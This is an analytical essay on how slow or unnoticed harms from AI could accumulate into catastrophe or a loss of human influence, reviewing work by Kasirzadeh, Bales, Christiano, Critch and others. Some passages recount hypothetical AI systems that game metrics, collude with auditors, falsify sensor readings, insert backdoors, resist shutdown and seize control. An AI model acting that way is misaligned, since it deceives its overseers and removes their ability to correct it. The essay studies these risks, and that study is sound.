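# Creeping and inconspicuous failures as pathways to AI-driven catastrophe

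## What creeping and inconspicuous failures are

Creeping and inconspicuous failures are two ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe without a sudden disaster that everyone sees. Both patterns are older than AI. Doctors have overprescribed antibiotics for many years, and some bacteria have become resistant as a result. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020), a paper on crisis management, includes this as an example of a slow-moving problem. No single prescription does much damage, and health authorities know that the damage is adding up.

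The first colonists who farmed in Australia and on the Pacific island of Mangareva exhausted the soil, a problem that was fast and invisible, unlike antibiotic resistance, which is slow and well known. Rain had already leached most of the nutrients out of the soil, but the land looked lush because the plants held what nutrients there were. The geographer Jared Diamond writes in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* that crops quickly used up the remainder and farming failed. The colonists could not perceive the problem because only modern chemical analysis can measure soil nutrients.

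A creeping failure builds up harm through many small steps, none of them catastrophic alone, whether or not people notice it. An inconspicuous failure, which may be slow or fast, is one that the people able to stop it do not notice, or do not recognise as a failure, while they could still act. The first definition is about pace, meaning how fast the harm builds up, and the second is about visibility, meaning how likely people able to act are to see the harm and recognise its cause in time.

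"Creeping" and "inconspicuous" are descriptive labels, because the literature has no settled names for these two kinds of failure. Writers on related ideas have mostly coined their own terms. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) uses "boring apocalypses" for indirect or drawn-out routes to disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes accumulative risk, in which many smaller AI-caused disruptions weaken society until it collapses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that gave them that influence. All three terms mainly describe the route or the pace, and could apply whether or not anyone notices.

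### Pace and visibility

Crossing the two properties gives four cells. The examples in them are hypothetical.

| | Those able to act notice | Those able to act do not notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Over ten years employers replace most of their junior staff with AI, and official statistics show the fall in hiring every quarter. | Over ten years managers come to approve whatever an AI system recommends. Output rises, and nobody records how seldom a person decides otherwise. |
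| **Fast** | An AI-run cyberattack shuts down a power grid, and the operators know within minutes. | An AI coding agent puts a backdoor (a concealed means of entry) into a software update. Thousands of companies install it overnight and nobody finds it. |

The top left cell shows that slow harm can be visible, and the bottom right cell shows that hidden harm can be fast. Neither property implies the other, so a remedy for one may not affect the other. Keeping records of how often managers overrule the system would make that failure visible without slowing it down. Delaying the software update by a month would slow the spread of the backdoor, but would help only if somebody used the month to look for it.

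Still, slow failures do tend to go unnoticed. One reason is noise. Diamond gives the example of global warming, where the trend is small compared with the changes in temperature from year to year. He imagines a rise of 0.17 degrees a year (much faster than the real one) among yearly swings of three, two, four, one and five degrees. At that rate, a decade of warming comes to 1.7 degrees, which is less than four of the five swings. Another reason is what Diamond calls "creeping normalcy". Each year is only slightly worse than the last, so people's idea of what is normal shifts with the trend, and it may take decades for anyone to realise how much better things used to be.

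Boin and colleagues draw on political science to argue that the public, the press and politicians can attend to only a few problems at once. A threat that appears as scattered minor incidents is less likely to be one of them. Officials may even make matters worse by handling an incident well, because attention then drifts away while the underlying threat keeps growing. People also often stop the harms they can see, so the harms that last for decades probably include a disproportionate number that nobody noticed.

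Slowness also has an advantage. Boin and colleagues point out that a creeping crisis, unlike a sudden one, gives authorities time to act. But that time is of little use if they don't know they need to act.

Pace here means the pace of harm, which is easy to confuse with the pace of AI progress. Kulveit and colleagues assume incremental improvements in AI and argue that these could lead to a gradual loss of human influence. But rapid progress could also cause harm slowly, because courts, ministries and large firms may take years to reorganise around a new tool. And a modest advance could cause harm within minutes if it is used in what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a tightly coupled system, whose parts depend on each other so closely that a small error spreads before anyone can intervene.

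Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a formula that helps to keep the two apart. They write $C_{\text{AI}}(t)$ for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time $t$ and $C_{\text{control}}(t)$ for society's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. The gap between them is

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t).$$

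If capability grows faster than control, the gap $G$ widens. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that little follows from this. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, safeguards may keep an adequate margin while the gap widens, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The formula also does not include harm, so a fast-growing $G$ is a reason to worry about what might happen, but it does not determine how quickly harm would build up once it began.

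### Four ways of not noticing

"Nobody noticed" can describe at least four situations, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest cases, nobody observes the harm. The colonists could not see soil nutrients. Distance can also hide harm. Diamond mentions a timber company that was Montana's largest private landowner but had its headquarters in Seattle, where executives might not realise that their forests had a serious weed problem. The managers in the table who approve every recommendation don't see the harm either, because their company keeps no record that would show the change. The remedy is to measure something nobody has been measuring.

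People may also observe the harm without tracing it to AI. Suppose that small firms in a poor region find it increasingly hard to borrow. Economists see the figures and blame interest rates, but the real cause is that several banks have bought similar AI systems that all misjudge the same kind of firm. More data on lending would not help much, because somebody would have to compare the banks' systems to find the cause. Boin and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which symptoms turn up in different places and forms, and the people dealing with them do not agree, or do not realise, that they share a cause.

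A harder case arises when people trace the effect to AI and think it acceptable. A ministry may know that an AI system drafts nearly all of its regulations and regard this as efficient. Whether this is an inconspicuous failure depends on why officials are content. If they have overlooked a fact, such as that no one left on the staff could draft or check a regulation unaided, they have failed to recognise a failure. If they know all the relevant facts and weigh them differently from their critics, the disagreement is about values, and it would be misleading to say they haven't noticed. A critic who claims that acceptance hides a failure ought to name the fact that people are missing. Otherwise, critics could describe any popular change as a failure that its supporters are too blind to see, and no evidence would count against the charge.

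In the remaining situation, people recognise the harm and its cause, agree that it is bad, and do nothing. This failure to respond does not make the problem inconspicuous, and better monitoring would not solve it. Diamond treats it as a separate step in how societies go wrong, and perhaps the most common. Until 1971, mining companies in Montana typically dumped waste containing copper and arsenic into rivers and ponds. The state then passed a law requiring them to clean up, but companies extracted the ore and declared bankruptcy before paying for the cleanup, which left citizens with billions of dollars in costs. The problem was hard to fix because a few firms had a great deal to gain, while the losses were spread thinly across many people. Boin and colleagues add that a society may knowingly live with a threat because it depends on whatever produces it, as with cheap antibiotics and big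 data.

In all four situations, the people who count are those able to act. An expert who sees the danger does not make the failure conspicuous, in the sense used here, if they cannot stop it and nobody in power believes them.

### How harm becomes final

Most slow or hidden harms are not catastrophes, let alone existential ones. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, including permanent loss of control over its own course. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Harm short of extinction counts only if it is permanent. For Bostrom, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable, because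 humanity could eventually recover. A world government of the same kind that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe, even with billions of people alive under it.

Some definitions of catastrophe make slow routes to it hard to describe. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Read strictly, this definition would rule out catastrophe by accumulation, which seems a poor way to settle whether it can happen. But Ord also describes the decisive moment as the point at which humanity failed. A slow process can contain such a point, so a looser reading would allow for slow catastrophes.

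That moment is the point of no return, after which people can no longer avert a catastrophe even if everyone sees it coming. It can come long before the worst of the harm. If governments handed their armies and police to AI systems that nobody could switch off, the handover might be peaceful and popular, and the damage might take decades to appear, but the chance to prevent it would already have gone. Boin and colleagues similarly observe that the last moment for intervening in a complex system may be one at which the system seems to be working perfectly.

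The point of no return also sets the deadline that the definition of an inconspicuous failure needs. Let the harm begin at time $t_0$, let people able to act recognise it at $t_R$, and let the point of no return fall at $t_N$. The failure is inconspicuous if

$$t_R - t_0 > t_N - t_0,$$

that is, if the detection delay on the left is longer than the time available on the right. A harm that takes forty years to become irreversible can go unrecognised for thirty and still leave ten years for action. A harm that becomes irreversible in a day leaves nothing if recognition takes two.

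People are slow to detect these failures partly because they watch proxy measures, which are measurable quantities used in place of the thing they care about. For example, a government may judge national well-being by gross domestic product (GDP). Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a video site wants satisfied viewers and trains its AI system to increase the hours they spend watching. The system may learn to show videos that provoke outrage, because these keep people watching longer than videos they would say they enjoyed. Hours would then rise while satisfaction fell, and a manager who looked only at hours would think the system was working.

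A proxy can also fail without anyone targeting it, if it stops tracking what it is meant to measure. Kulveit and colleagues give GDP as a possible example. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. As long as people do most of the work and most of the buying, a growing economy is reasonable evidence that people are getting some of what they want. If AI systems did the work and took a rising share of the resources, GDP could grow quickly while becoming a much weaker indicator of human welfare. The mechanism requires nothing unusual, but Kulveit and colleagues are describing a future they fear and have no measurements of it.

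A warning shot, a visible and survivable failure that could prompt people to prevent a worse one, might shorten the delay. Boin and colleagues use a related idea from the political scientist John Kingdon, the "focusing event", which briefly draws everyone's attention to one problem. Experts in the Netherlands had warned for years about organised crime and its influence on public institutions, but politicians had not made it a priority. On 18 September 2019 an assassin killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer representing a key witness against a gang leader, outside his house in Amsterdam. By the next day politicians were calling for a broad response. A faulty AI trading system that crashed one stock market for an afternoon might prompt similar calls for action on AI in finance, provided that investigators could show what had caused the crash. Creeping failures produce plenty of small incidents, but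 each may be too minor, or too hard to connect with the others, to alarm anyone.

### Older ideas about slow disaster

Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks already included slow ones. Its four categories are "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (human life continues but never reaches a posthuman stage), "shrieks" (it reaches one, but only a very narrow version of what would be desirable) and "whimpers". In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things people value have almost or entirely disappeared. His main example is evolution that favours whatever spreads fastest, such as space colonisers who spend all their resources on sending out more colonisers. This might take a very long time, but Bostrom thought it could matter for policy now, because near-term choices may start the process and nobody may be able to halt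 it afterwards.

Whimpers resemble creeping and inconspicuous failures but differ in two ways. A whimper begins only after humanity has become something posthuman, whereas a creeping failure could happen to people much like those alive today. A whimper also does not have to be hidden. Bostrom's other example is conquest by hostile aliens, which the inhabitants would presumably notice. He counts it as a whimper only because a civilisation spread across a vast region of space would take a long time to destroy.

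Creeping normalcy comes closer to joining the two properties, since it explains how slowness can conceal a change. Diamond attributes the phrase to politicians and applies it mainly to environmental decline. Karin Kuhlemann's *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2018) applies the idea to global catastrophes and distinguishes "sexy" from "unsexy" risks. According to Nathaniel Cooke's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, sexy risks are easy to categorise, start suddenly and involve impressive technology. One example is a hostile AI takeover, which falls clearly within computer science, neuroscience and philosophy. Unsexy risks build up gradually, stem mainly from ordinary human behaviour and attitudes, and cross disciplines, so no existing institution is plainly responsible for them. They often consist of latent damage to things that people hold in common, and people adjust their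 idea of normal as the damage grows.

Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation, and one can doubt that choice while accepting her account of why researchers neglect such problems. Her classification is less useful for AI because it ties gradual build-up to non-technological causes. A slow harm from AI would be messy and gradual, like her "unsexy" risks, but technological, like her "sexy" ones.

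The "creeping crisis" of Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard is the closest predecessor of the distinction between pace and visibility. They define it as a threat to shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, is foreshadowed by precursor events, receives varying amounts of attention, and meets an inadequate response from the authorities. Their two main variables are the development of the threat and the attention it gets, and they stress that these can change independently. The pace can also change, so a crisis may creep, erupt and then take years to fade. They borrow an earlier scheme that classifies crises by how fast they begin and end. In this scheme, a "cathartic" crisis builds slowly and ends quickly, while a "long-shadow" crisis builds quickly and ends slowly. Two of their examples come from digital technology, namely the accumulation of personal data by companies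 and governments, and the growth of social media.

Boin and colleagues are less consistent about whether a creeping crisis is recognised. They say at one point that it is unrecognised, and soon afterwards that a society may collectively recognise one and choose to ignore it. They presumably group these situations together because both allow a threat to grow. For AI this category is too broad, because detecting an unrecognised threat is a different problem from finding someone willing to make the sacrifices needed to stop one that everyone already recognises.

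## The view that many small AI harms can add up to catastrophe

A society can usually survive a single failure, such as a bank collapse or a power grid outage, because the parts that still work help repair the part that doesn't. The argument for catastrophe by accumulation is that many small AI harms could weaken a society's resilience, its capacity to absorb shocks and recover. A shock that the society would once have survived could then ruin it. If this is right, fraud, surveillance and job losses, which people usually treat as ordinary social problems, are also relevant to humanity's survival.

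### From small disruptions to collapse

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. According to the decisive hypothesis, the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events. A standard example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system that is far more capable than any human and aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes resources and prevents people from switching it off so that it can make more paperclips, and humanity dies as a side effect. According to the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions can weaken society until a triggering event is enough to cause an unrecoverable collapse, even if no single AI system is capable of ending civilisation.

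In a hypothetical case, AI-generated scams teach bank customers to distrust messages from their banks. When hackers then use AI to break into several banks, the two disruptions interact, because customers ignore the genuine warnings and lose more money than they otherwise would. The banks become less resilient as they spend their reserves on compensation. Later, a false rumour about one bank spreads online. A few years earlier it would have caused only brief trouble, but now it triggers runs on a dozen banks, and wages and pensions go unpaid. This is still far from the end of civilisation. The accumulative hypothesis requires similar failures across the economy, politics and the armed forces, with trouble in each making the others worse.

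Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another, to examine how AI harms such as scams and hacking might interact, even if each seems manageable on its own. In her account, a disturbance starts small, spreads along connections, grows, and may push the whole system past a threshold into a different state. For example, a trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets, and the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. AI could make a disturbance grow because one system's mistakes become another's inputs, or because a feedback loop amplifies the disturbance. In one such loop, governments might respond to public resistance to AI surveillance with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions with each cycle.

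Two societies facing the same harms could therefore be at very different risk, depending on how closely the harms are connected. This also means that cutting a connection may do more good than reducing a harm. In the banking example, giving customers a reliable way to check that a message is genuine would not make hacking less frequent, but it would stop the scams from making the hacking worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with the "perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs. Deepfakes (convincing AI-made fakes of real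 people or events) have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people who know they are under surveillance censor themselves.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

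The trigger in this story, an attack that blacks out much of three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the preceding years of decline contributed to the collapse. The story would illustrate the hypothesis better if the trigger were something societies have already survived, such as a banking crisis or a regional blackout.

The step from collapse to permanent collapse also needs more argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the claim that AI could cause severe disruption is weaker than the claim that it could cause extinction or another permanent loss. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. She cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. This interconnection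 helps explain how a collapse could become global. It also gives some reason to expect a slow recovery, since there would be no unaffected neighbours to help. But a slow recovery would not make the collapse permanent, and civilisation survived the global shock of COVID-19.

### How one harm can make another worse

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. The philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies this idea to AI and divides the argument into three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms. These will interact, so that the total is much worse than it would be if each harm occurred in isolation. And the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. If $H$ stands for the amount of harm, the second claim says that for two harms $A$ and $B$,

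$$H(A \text{ and } B) \gg H(A) + H(B),$$

where $\gg$ means "is much greater than".

Bales begins with assumptions that rule out the usual decisive scenarios. Power is divided among many people and institutions. Change is slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools, and no AI agent is so insatiable that it would conquer the world to pursue a goal such as making paperclips. Meanwhile, AI rapidly becomes more capable and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and research. Bales does not argue for these assumptions, and they constrain only the starting conditions. One small group may still end up with nearly all the power, for instance.

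Four of the seven harms on his list involve misuse: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. Surveillance here includes AI's ability to infer private facts, such as a person's mental health, from what they post online. The fifth harm is accidents, which could do more damage even if they became rarer, because the failure of one AI system might bring down many services that relied on it. The last two, lower wages or unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power, require neither malice nor malfunction. Bales illustrates the cost of cyberattacks with the WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. That loss is serious but far smaller than an existential catastrophe, so his argument relies heavily on interactions between the harms.

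Bales looks for ways in which some harms could weaken society's ability to deal with all the others, instead of arguing through each of the 21 pairs that seven harms make. He draws on Peter Turchin, and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, to argue that one way is through rising inequality, which makes more people compete for elite positions. Those who fail may try to overthrow the existing elite, with support from a resentful public, and the conflict weakens the state. An emergency can also use up the people and money needed for the next one. At the worst points of the COVID-19 pandemic, the British health system had little spare capacity, and a long series of disasters can leave a community too exhausted to respond well.

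Inequality could also make a creeping failure inconspicuous to the people with the most power to solve it, even though its victims see it every day. If an AI failure closes a public hospital, for example, rich people can go to a private one, so they may hardly be aware of the problem and may have little reason to solve it. Disinformation also makes such failures harder to solve, because people who can't agree on what is happening will struggle to agree on what to do.

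Bales then describes three routes from interacting harms to existential catastrophe, which explain better than a general breakdown does why the damage would be permanent. A small group could use autonomous weapons and surveillance to gain power and keep it indefinitely. People could hand over most important decisions to AI systems and lose influence without any shock. Or an AI system could seize control of a society too divided to recognise the attempt and organise against it. In this last case, accumulated harms would enable the kind of takeover the decisive hypothesis describes, so the two hypotheses are compatible. Someone who thinks takeover is the main danger still has reason to care how well society is functioning when an AI system attempts one.

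Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He compares his approach with NASA's, which studies how a space mission could fail without first proving that it will. He therefore concentrates on how AI could do harm and mostly sets aside how it could help, for instance by improving cyber defence more than attack. This is a reasonable way to decide what to study, but it does not yield a probability. Three claims can each be plausible while their combination is unlikely. To use invented figures, suppose the first claim has a 90% chance of being true, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 5% if the other two are. The chance that all three are true is then just over 2%. Even that chance would justify a great deal of work, given what is at stake.

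### Why a small shock might be enough

Liu and colleagues argue that research on existential risk has concentrated on hazards, which are external sources of danger, and neglected two other things that determine whether a society survives. A vulnerability is a weakness within society that makes it more likely to succumb. Exposure is the contact between the hazard and the vulnerability. For example, an earthquake is a hazard, and buildings that fall down when the ground shakes are a vulnerability. Constructing those buildings in an earthquake zone exposes them. Liu and colleagues express the relationship as a product:

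$$\text{existential risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure}.$$

Some hazards are so large that the other two terms hardly matter. If a physics experiment destroyed the conditions for life on Earth, for instance, good institutions would not help. But the product can also be large when the hazard is modest and the vulnerability is extreme, so a collapse could conceivably happen without a dramatic cause. A vulnerability still does no damage until something acts on it, but Liu and colleagues think that a large number of minor, unnoticed events could trigger the collapse.

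Several of Liu and colleagues' examples concern uniformity. If farmers everywhere grow the same few staple crops, one engineered crop disease could threaten the world's food supply. If most computers contain chips with the same security flaw, attackers can exploit it almost anywhere. A society that used the same few AI models for lending, medicine and policing would be vulnerable in a similar way. They also suggest that AI could contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, if unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda damaged international cooperation so badly that countries could not deal with other dangers, such as climate change or engineered diseases.

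The formula has no units, and nobody can use it to calculate a risk. It shows that a small hazard could in principle be enough to cause a catastrophe, but it gives no reason to think that any actual society is that vulnerable. To support that claim, Liu and colleagues cite historical studies of civilisations that small outside shocks destabilised. Those collapses were limited in extent, but they worry that a global one is now possible because once-separate civilisations have merged. The practical advice to reduce vulnerabilities, for example by keeping several independent systems in use, is more secure than the historical argument because it can protect people even against hazards that nobody has thought of.

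### A worked example

The following example is invented. Suppose that a single number measures a society's resilience. It starts at 100, and society collapses if it falls below 50. Every year, small shocks cost 2 points more than recovery restores, so after $t$ years resilience is

$$R_t = 100 - 2t.$$

A large shock then takes off another 40 points. If the shock comes in year 5, when resilience has fallen to 90, it leaves exactly 50 and society survives. The same shock in year 6, when resilience is 88, leaves 48 and society collapses. People looking back would probably blame the large shock, but they would have survived it a year earlier, before resilience fell by another 2 points in a year much like the ones before it.

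If society recovered 2 more points every year, recovery would offset the small shocks and resilience would stay at 100. A shock of 40 would leave resilience at 60 whenever it struck, so society would not collapse, even though the AI harms were as numerous and severe as before. Without the extra recovery, society would eventually collapse even if no large shock came. Resilience would fall to 50 in year 25, and the next year's small shocks would take it below the threshold.

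The example assumes that a society that survives the large shock soon regains the 40 points. Otherwise, the survivors of year 5 would still be at 50, and the small shocks would make them collapse in year 6. It also treats collapse as impossible at 50 and certain at 49, but nobody knows where the threshold lies or how large the next shock will be. A single number is also a crude measure because resilience is always resilience to a particular threat, as *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) points out. A country with excellent flood defences may be helpless against a run on its banks. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes divide resilience into several linked capacities, and AI could weaken some while strengthening others.

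Perhaps the most important omission is that harms may grow as resilience falls. An exhausted health service makes more mistakes, and these exhaust it further. Suppose that the yearly loss is 2 points plus a tenth of whatever society has already lost. Then

$$R_t = 100 - 20\,(1.1^t - 1).$$

The shock of 40 in year 5 now causes collapse, and without it society collapses in year 14 instead of year 26. Delay also makes the problem harder to fix. At the start, 2 extra points of yearly recovery would prevent the decline, but after ten years it would take more than 5 just to keep resilience from falling further.

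*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a formal model with an even sharper threshold. In the model, the capacity to adapt changes as AI assistance replaces exploration. Under some conditions this capacity has two stable levels, one high and one at zero, with an unstable level between them. If capacity falls below the unstable level, it keeps falling towards zero, even though anyone who had stayed above that threshold could still sustain the high level. People could cross the threshold while still doing their ordinary work well, because current performance may be a poor guide to how well they would cope with a new situation. But these results follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence that real societies behave this way.

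### Whether the harms would interact and outrun recovery

The claim that harms would interact is separate from the claim that they would outpace recovery. In the first version of the worked example, the harms do not interact, yet society still collapses because it recovers too slowly. Harms could also interact strongly but remain manageable if people repaired the damage quickly enough. The view is right only if damage exceeds recovery for long enough to matter, and the main reason its supporters give for expecting this is that harms would interact.

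There are good reasons to expect some interaction between harms. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, identify three ways that crises in different global systems can become connected. The systems may be under a common stress, one crisis may set off another, or the crises may reinforce each other. With AI, a common stress could come from a flaw in a widely used model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes how many independent services could share the same failure modes, so that an apparent variety of suppliers would offer little protection. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that harm can arise from the way AI systems interact with each other and with human institutions, even if every system works exactly as intended.

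Reliance on AI could also remove the alternatives that people would need in a crisis. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, quotes an expert on food and water security who says that relying too heavily on any one technique makes farming less resilient, while diverse crops and methods make it more resilient. The report also suggests that AI could lead communities to lose local knowledge they depend on. The mechanism is familiar, since farmers who have forgotten how to manage without a system are in more trouble when it fails, but the report's claims are experts' judgements and not measurements of a decline that AI has caused.

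Crises have interacted before. *Understanding polycrisis definitions applications and responses* quotes an account of the 2008–2009 financial crisis in which financial stress combined with limits on oil supply and long-term strains on food production. The result was bankruptcies, higher food prices and political unrest around the world. But that crisis, too, fell far short of an existential catastrophe. It supports the claim that harms in different systems can multiply much more strongly than the claim that they would overwhelm recovery.

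This second claim is the weakest part of the argument. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's feedback loops always reinforce harm and never counteract it, as if people would watch society deteriorate without trying to stop it. This is not quite fair to her, because she allows for temporary recoveries and says that society's capacity for self-correction would diminish as damage accumulates. But her argument requires that capacity to diminish faster than people can rebuild it, and she supports this with a scenario, not measurements. She acknowledges that researchers still have to work out where the critical thresholds lie, how the harms combine, and when correction would no longer contain them, and she proposes computer simulations as a next step. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) likewise describes research on the risks from interacting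 AI systems as only beginning.

The four mechanisms in Bales's paper fill part of this gap, since each explains how harm could weaken society's ability to respond. However, harm also gives people a reason to respond. Bales mentions that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which could reduce other AI harms, and that AI might make governments more capable. He sets these possibilities aside because he is interested in the cases where things go badly wrong. An estimate of how often things would go wrong would have to include these possibilities, along with everything else societies do to adapt.

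Differences between countries may also keep the harms from peaking everywhere at once. Jedlička argues that the European Union's protections for workers may help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy may allow it to restrict harmful uses of AI. If so, regions in good condition could help those in crisis recover. This is less reassuring if every region depends on the same few AI companies, and Jedlička notes that most of the leading systems come from the American technology industry.

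Public resistance would not necessarily make society safer. Jedlička expects AI to provoke serious social conflict, perhaps between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost their jobs to it. Such a conflict could force governments to slow the technology down or share its benefits more widely. But it could also divide countries and distract their governments for years, making the attempt to correct the damage another shock to society.

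## The view that people can lose influence while life seems to improve

People could lose control over their future without civilisation collapsing, even while their lives improve. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading. This would be a creeping failure, because no single step would be catastrophic. Unlike a collapse, it could also be inconspicuous, because people tend to judge how things are going by their income, health and safety, all of which could be improving.

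### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaign trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was any good. It is also easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live good lives.

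Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano thinks machine learning, in which computers learn from data or from trial and error, will strengthen this bias because it can search a huge number of strategies for the one that scores best.

Suppose a city asks an AI system to advise its police, and judges the results by how many crimes people report. Reports fall, partly because the system recommends better patrols and partly because it recommends a longer reporting form. Officials notice the form, shorten it, and start a survey of how safe people feel. The system then finds that reassuring publicity raises the survey score more cheaply than patrols do. Officials could correct this too, but every correction requires somebody to understand the system's strategies, which keep getting more complicated. In Christiano's account, people eventually need AI to correct the measures as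 well, and that AI also pursues something easy to measure. Police forces end up hiding their failures, companies profit by manipulating their customers, and legislators pass laws that only seem to solve problems.

Meanwhile, people do get richer for a while. Many have a vague sense that something is wrong, but reform movements don't know what to fix, and well-informed people disagree about whether things are getting better or worse. Most people may never agree that the world has gone off course. None of this requires AI systems that seek power for themselves, which Christiano discusses in the second part of his essay.

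Christiano's claim that measures diverge from goals when they are optimized hard, known as Goodhart's law, is well supported. His claim that bad measures could lead to a permanent loss of influence is harder to establish. Institutions have always pursued flawed measures, and people have often noticed and replaced them. His conclusion follows only if AI gets better at exploiting measures faster than people get better at repairing them. He gives a reason to expect this but no evidence about the rates. His scenario also assumes that researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. AI advisers that really tried to help people understand the world might warn them in time.

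Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes what could happen if people worked hard to repair their measures. Outer alignment means giving an AI system a training objective that matches what people want. In this story, the systems learn the objective people set, which is to produce results that look good, but results can look good without being what people want.

AI systems run factories, invest money and design drones, and soon people can judge their work only by the results. The early failures are easy to fix. A financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications so that all seems well. People respond by penalising any fraud that comes to light later, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors.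 These fixes work, and people become healthier and happier in every way they can measure. But AI systems build and run the new sensors too, and eventually nobody can tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons without asking another AI system. Finally, the machines seize the sensors, make them show good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

The ending is sudden, but people had already lost their chance to prevent it, because they could no longer check the sensors themselves. Christiano does not present the story as his best guess. Alignment is somewhat harder in it than he expects, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. The story also moves quickly, taking about three years to go from a merely strange world to one that AI has completely transformed. He says it would be significantly less scary if this took much longer, since people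 would have more time to solve the problem. That is a reason to see the danger here as people's failure to use the extra time, rather than slowness itself.

### An economy that does not need people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a similar story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), but in his version no single company or AI system is to blame. Technology companies sell AI tools that can do most of a manager's job, and businesses that don't use them fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, begin to trade mostly with one another because they can negotiate faster, and they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages, and people can buy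 many goods at very low prices.

This abundance makes it hard to object. Courts that judge companies by their effect on consumers struggle to find harm, and the companies have switched to digital currencies that leave auditors little to examine. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually everyone realises that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, but by then people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen people need to live.

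Critch then varies the story, but the ending stays the same. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of falling behind. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will catch up, but the group still gets there. If competition pushes companies towards automation in the same way, reforming or closing one company would achieve little, because another would take its place.

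If each company's AI faithfully served its shareholders, the company could be as automated and efficient as its rivals and still pay its profits to people, who would spend them on food and clean water. The companies in Critch's story don't do this because their real objectives come from training that nobody fully understands. His story therefore depends on misaligned AI as well as competition, and it is unclear how much harm competition alone would do.

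### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its users asked. They base this argument on a distinction between two ways people keep institutions working for them.

Explicit control consists of deliberate attempts to steer an institution, such as voting, going on strike, or boycotting a company. People also have implicit control because institutions need them to function. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who lets the population starve will soon have no army, even if no one can vote. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate implicit control because they have never seen a society without it.

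AI could remove implicit control by doing the work that institutions now need people to do. This would weaken explicit control as well. A strike puts pressure on an employer who cannot replace the strikers, but a company that could run on AI might dismiss them. The right to strike could therefore become useless without any change in the law.

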